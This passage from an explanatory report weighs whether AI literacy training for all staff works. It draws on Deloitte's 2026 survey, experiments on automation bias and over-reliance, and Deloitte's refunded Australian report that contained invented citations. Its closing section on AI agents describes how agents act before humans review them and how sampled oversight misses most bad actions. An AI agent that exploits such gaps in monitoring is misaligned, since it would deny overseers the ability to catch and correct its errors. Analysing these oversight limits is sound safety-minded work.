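The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives advice close to Ammanath's on what to teach. It recommends, but does not require, that companies start with the basics of data and AI, move on to the risks of the systems they use, and then train people for their roles. It also advises companies to keep records of what they taught, for how long and to whom, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if somebody comes to harm.

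### How the programme can fail

A company could follow all this advice on paper and still get little from it, most easily by running a single course and stopping. Suppose the pharmacy trains its staff in January, and in June the vendor adds an AI agent that writes advertisements and buys space for them without waiting for approval. Staff who learned to check a list of suggested advertisements may not realise there is no longer a list to check. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training because systems and their uses change, and Ammanath told Diligent that companies need to provide continuous learning because new tools constantly appear.

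Training can also fail because there is no escalation route. If the intern can report the folic acid problem only to a manager who has promised to launch the advertisements on Friday, the manager may thank the intern and do nothing. The intern, and anyone who hears the story, would then learn that reporting is pointless. Trained employees would stop reporting concerns, and the steering committee could easily conclude that the company had no problems. The committee could check by sending an invented concern through the company's reporting system and timing the reply.

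The third danger is to count completed courses as competence. Deloitte invites recruits to join "thousands of Deloitte professionals who've reached 100% AI fluency", but the figures it publishes are for training taken. An employee who took one short course counts towards the 100% as much as one who earned a technical certificate. Jim Rowan, Deloitte's head of AI, was more careful, saying at an event reported by Fortune that fluency should not be an end goal in itself.

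A company that wanted to measure competence could give its staff a realistic piece of AI output with a mistake in it. If 980 of 1,000 employees had finished the course, but only 400 noticed the mistake and 150 knew where to report it, the 98% completion rate would greatly overstate their competence. Article 4 doesn't require such a test, though the Bundesnetzagentur recommends checking regularly whether the training has met its objectives.

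## Does the evidence support training everyone?

Deloitte's survey of business leaders supports Ammanath's claim that companies are short of staff who understand AI. Experiments have had mixed results on the separate question of whether a course makes staff better at catching AI's mistakes.

### The 2026 survey

For its *State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. They ranged from directors to board members. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business, and 1,200 were in the United States. All had some say in their company's AI work, and all the companies already used AI every day. Deloitte also interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders.

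The leaders named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. Only 20% thought their company was highly prepared for AI in talent, compared with 42% in strategy. In response, 53% of companies were educating the broader workforce, and 48% were designing and carrying out upskilling and reskilling. No other change on Deloitte's list, such as redesigning career paths or rewarding people for using AI, was under way at more than 36% of companies.

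The survey also gives some support to Ammanath's argument about adoption. Fewer than 60% of workers with access to approved AI tools use them daily. Among non-technical workers, 21% would rather not use AI but will if they have to, and 4% distrust and avoid it. If literacy does reduce fear, as she says, it could help many workers.

But all of this evidence comes from what leaders say about their companies. Deloitte didn't test any workers, compare trained staff with untrained staff, or count the problems each group reported. A leader whose AI project has disappointed may also find it easier to blame the staff's skills than the plan. And the sample leaves out companies that haven't started using AI, which may need basic training most.

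Deloitte sells AI advice and training, so it has a commercial interest in the answers too. It uses the web page for its survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), to invite readers to start their "Agentic Journey with Deloitte". It benefits if companies conclude that they have bought AI but still lack the skills or controls to use it well. That is a reason to want independent evidence for the recommendations, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

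### Training instead of redesigning jobs

Deloitte criticises companies for building AI fluency instead of redesigning work. While 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, 82% expected AI to fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within three years.

Its example is a loan officer who used to rely on her own judgement and now gets recommendations from an AI system. She needs to know when to override it and how to explain the decision to a customer. Suppose she used to spend 40 minutes on each application and the bank now expects her to spend eight. A course can teach her that the system makes mistakes with unusual applicants, but it can't give her time to look for those mistakes or protect her if she overrules the system and the borrower defaults.

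Ammanath co-wrote the report, so this criticism is partly her own, but it exposes a gap in her three steps. A bank could form a steering committee, train everyone and set up a way to report concerns, and still give the loan officer only eight minutes.

The 84% figure supports the criticism less well than it seems to. In the same survey, 64% of companies said they were redesigning key processes around AI or transforming their business more deeply. It's hard to redesign a key process without changing anybody's job, so the leaders may have understood the questions differently. Deloitte also doesn't show that companies with redesigned jobs catch more of AI's errors. And redesigning jobs would be a much bigger consulting project for Deloitte than running a course.

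### Experiments on catching mistakes

A person who works with AI can go wrong by accepting a bad answer or rejecting a good one. Training is useful only if it reduces one of these errors more than it increases the other.

A short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not reduce students' over-reliance on its wrong answers in an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

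Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they correctly accepted or rejected ChatGPT's answer in about 4.6 of eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the other group. The text may have made students warier of ChatGPT's answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

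The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit, and the students spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which a short text did make people less likely to accept wrong advice. But they excluded five students who had read the text in under 30 seconds, and some employees probably rush through compulsory online training too.

Practice seems to work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how chatbots fail, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

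The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, but their final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

This is the best evidence here that training can change how people check AI, but the school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also too soon to know whether the habit lasts.

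Clerc and colleagues also asked the pupils about AI beforehand, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers barely correlated with how well they did. A company that asks its staff whether they feel fluent may learn very little about whether they can catch a mistake.

More training doesn't make people immune to AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no errors, a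 gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with errors, since the scores also cover the three without.

All of these doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But these doctors had 20 hours of training, far more than most companies would give an accountant or a marketing intern, and they were working in their own field.

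Consultants have had similar trouble. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short lesson in writing prompts. On a business case that the researchers had designed to defeat the model, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two AI groups. So the lesson didn't bring its group up to the level of those without AI, though it taught them how to get answers, not how to check them. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the study first appeared in September 2023, and current models might well solve the same case.

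Ammanath's accountant relies more on knowing accounting than on knowing AI, and professional knowledge does help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists did better, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly.

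There is some evidence that people who think they understand AI are too sure of themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logic questions from an American law school admission test, half of them with AI. The AI users did better but overestimated how well they did, and those who rated themselves as more AI literate overestimated more. Nobody had trained them, so the experiments don't show that courses cause overconfidence. Confident people may rate both their AI literacy and their answers too highly.

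In a different study, *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy did more checking. That is also only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to learn about AI.

The study closest to an ordinary office doesn't settle whether to train everyone. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment for Microsoft with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some learned the features of Microsoft's AI assistant, and others learned to treat it as a "thought partner". The best documents from the thought-partner group were better than the best from the other group, but one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which may explain some of the difference. Everybody got some kind of training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers graded the documents but didn't test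 whether employees could catch the assistant's errors.

None of these experiments tested whether people would report a fault to somebody else, which is what Ammanath most wants from employees. Several also included far more errors than a company would tolerate. Users soon have a reason to check an AI tool that gets half its answers wrong, but if only one answer in 200 is wrong, an employee may check for weeks without finding an error and then stop checking.

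### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Deloitte has had its own trouble checking AI output. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte's Australian firm on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors. He noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and knew at once that AI had probably invented it (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, and a corrected version appeared in early October. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a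 generative AI system from Azure OpenAI and said that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations.

The government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over 97,000 of that, or about 22%. In November, Fortune (2025) reported on apparently invented research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

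The Australian case shows that a firm selling advice on trustworthy AI can still fail to check its own work. It doesn't show that training failed, because neither Paoli nor CFO Dive reports whether the report's writers had taken an AI course, and Deloitte's Australian firm is legally separate from the American one. We also can't tell from two bad reports how often Deloitte makes such mistakes, or whether it makes fewer than firms that train nobody.

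Rudge caught the error because he knew the professor's work, which no general course on AI would have taught him. But a junior employee with no legal knowledge could have found it by searching for the book's title, and a basic course would have taught that employee that AI models invent references. If the report had 150 references and each took three minutes to check, the job would have taken seven and a half hours, so somebody would still have had to assign it and allow a day for it.

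Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, similarly told CFO Dive that accounting firms should train staff to use AI effectively and ethically, and review its output as if an intern or new hire had written it.

### AI agents

In all of these experiments, people could look at an AI's answer before deciding what to do with it, but an AI agent can act before anyone sees its decision. Deloitte describes an airline that uses agents to rebook passengers and reroute their bags. Suppose an agent gives a family 20 minutes to change planes at an airport where the walk takes 30. A check-in clerk who saw the booking would spot the problem, but she may learn of it only after the family has missed the second flight.

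A record of what the agent did would be of limited help to her. If the agent changes 5,000 bookings a day and she has time to read 100, she sees 2% of them. If 10 of the 5,000 are bad, she would come across one about every five days, and the training experiments suggest that she wouldn't always recognise it.

In the 2026 survey, 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately and 74% expected to within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature system for governing them. In its press release, Deloitte (2026) gives the 21% as a share of the companies planning to use agents, but the full report gives it as a share of all companies surveyed. If the full report is right, at least 53% of all companies surveyed expected to be using agents within two years and didn't yet have mature governance. They had time to build it, but the 21% relies on leaders' own judgment that their governance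 was mature.

Deloitte recommends that companies decide which actions an agent may take without approval, monitor agents as they work, and keep full records of what they do. Most of that is specialist work. A former telecommunications executive told Deloitte that agents would at first create more work for existing staff, who would have to monitor them. People who monitor agents need much more than basic AI literacy.

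The check-in clerk can rebook the family and report the mistake. Her report is most useful if someone can then search the agent's records for other passengers with the same 20-minute connection and stop the agent from making more of those bookings.
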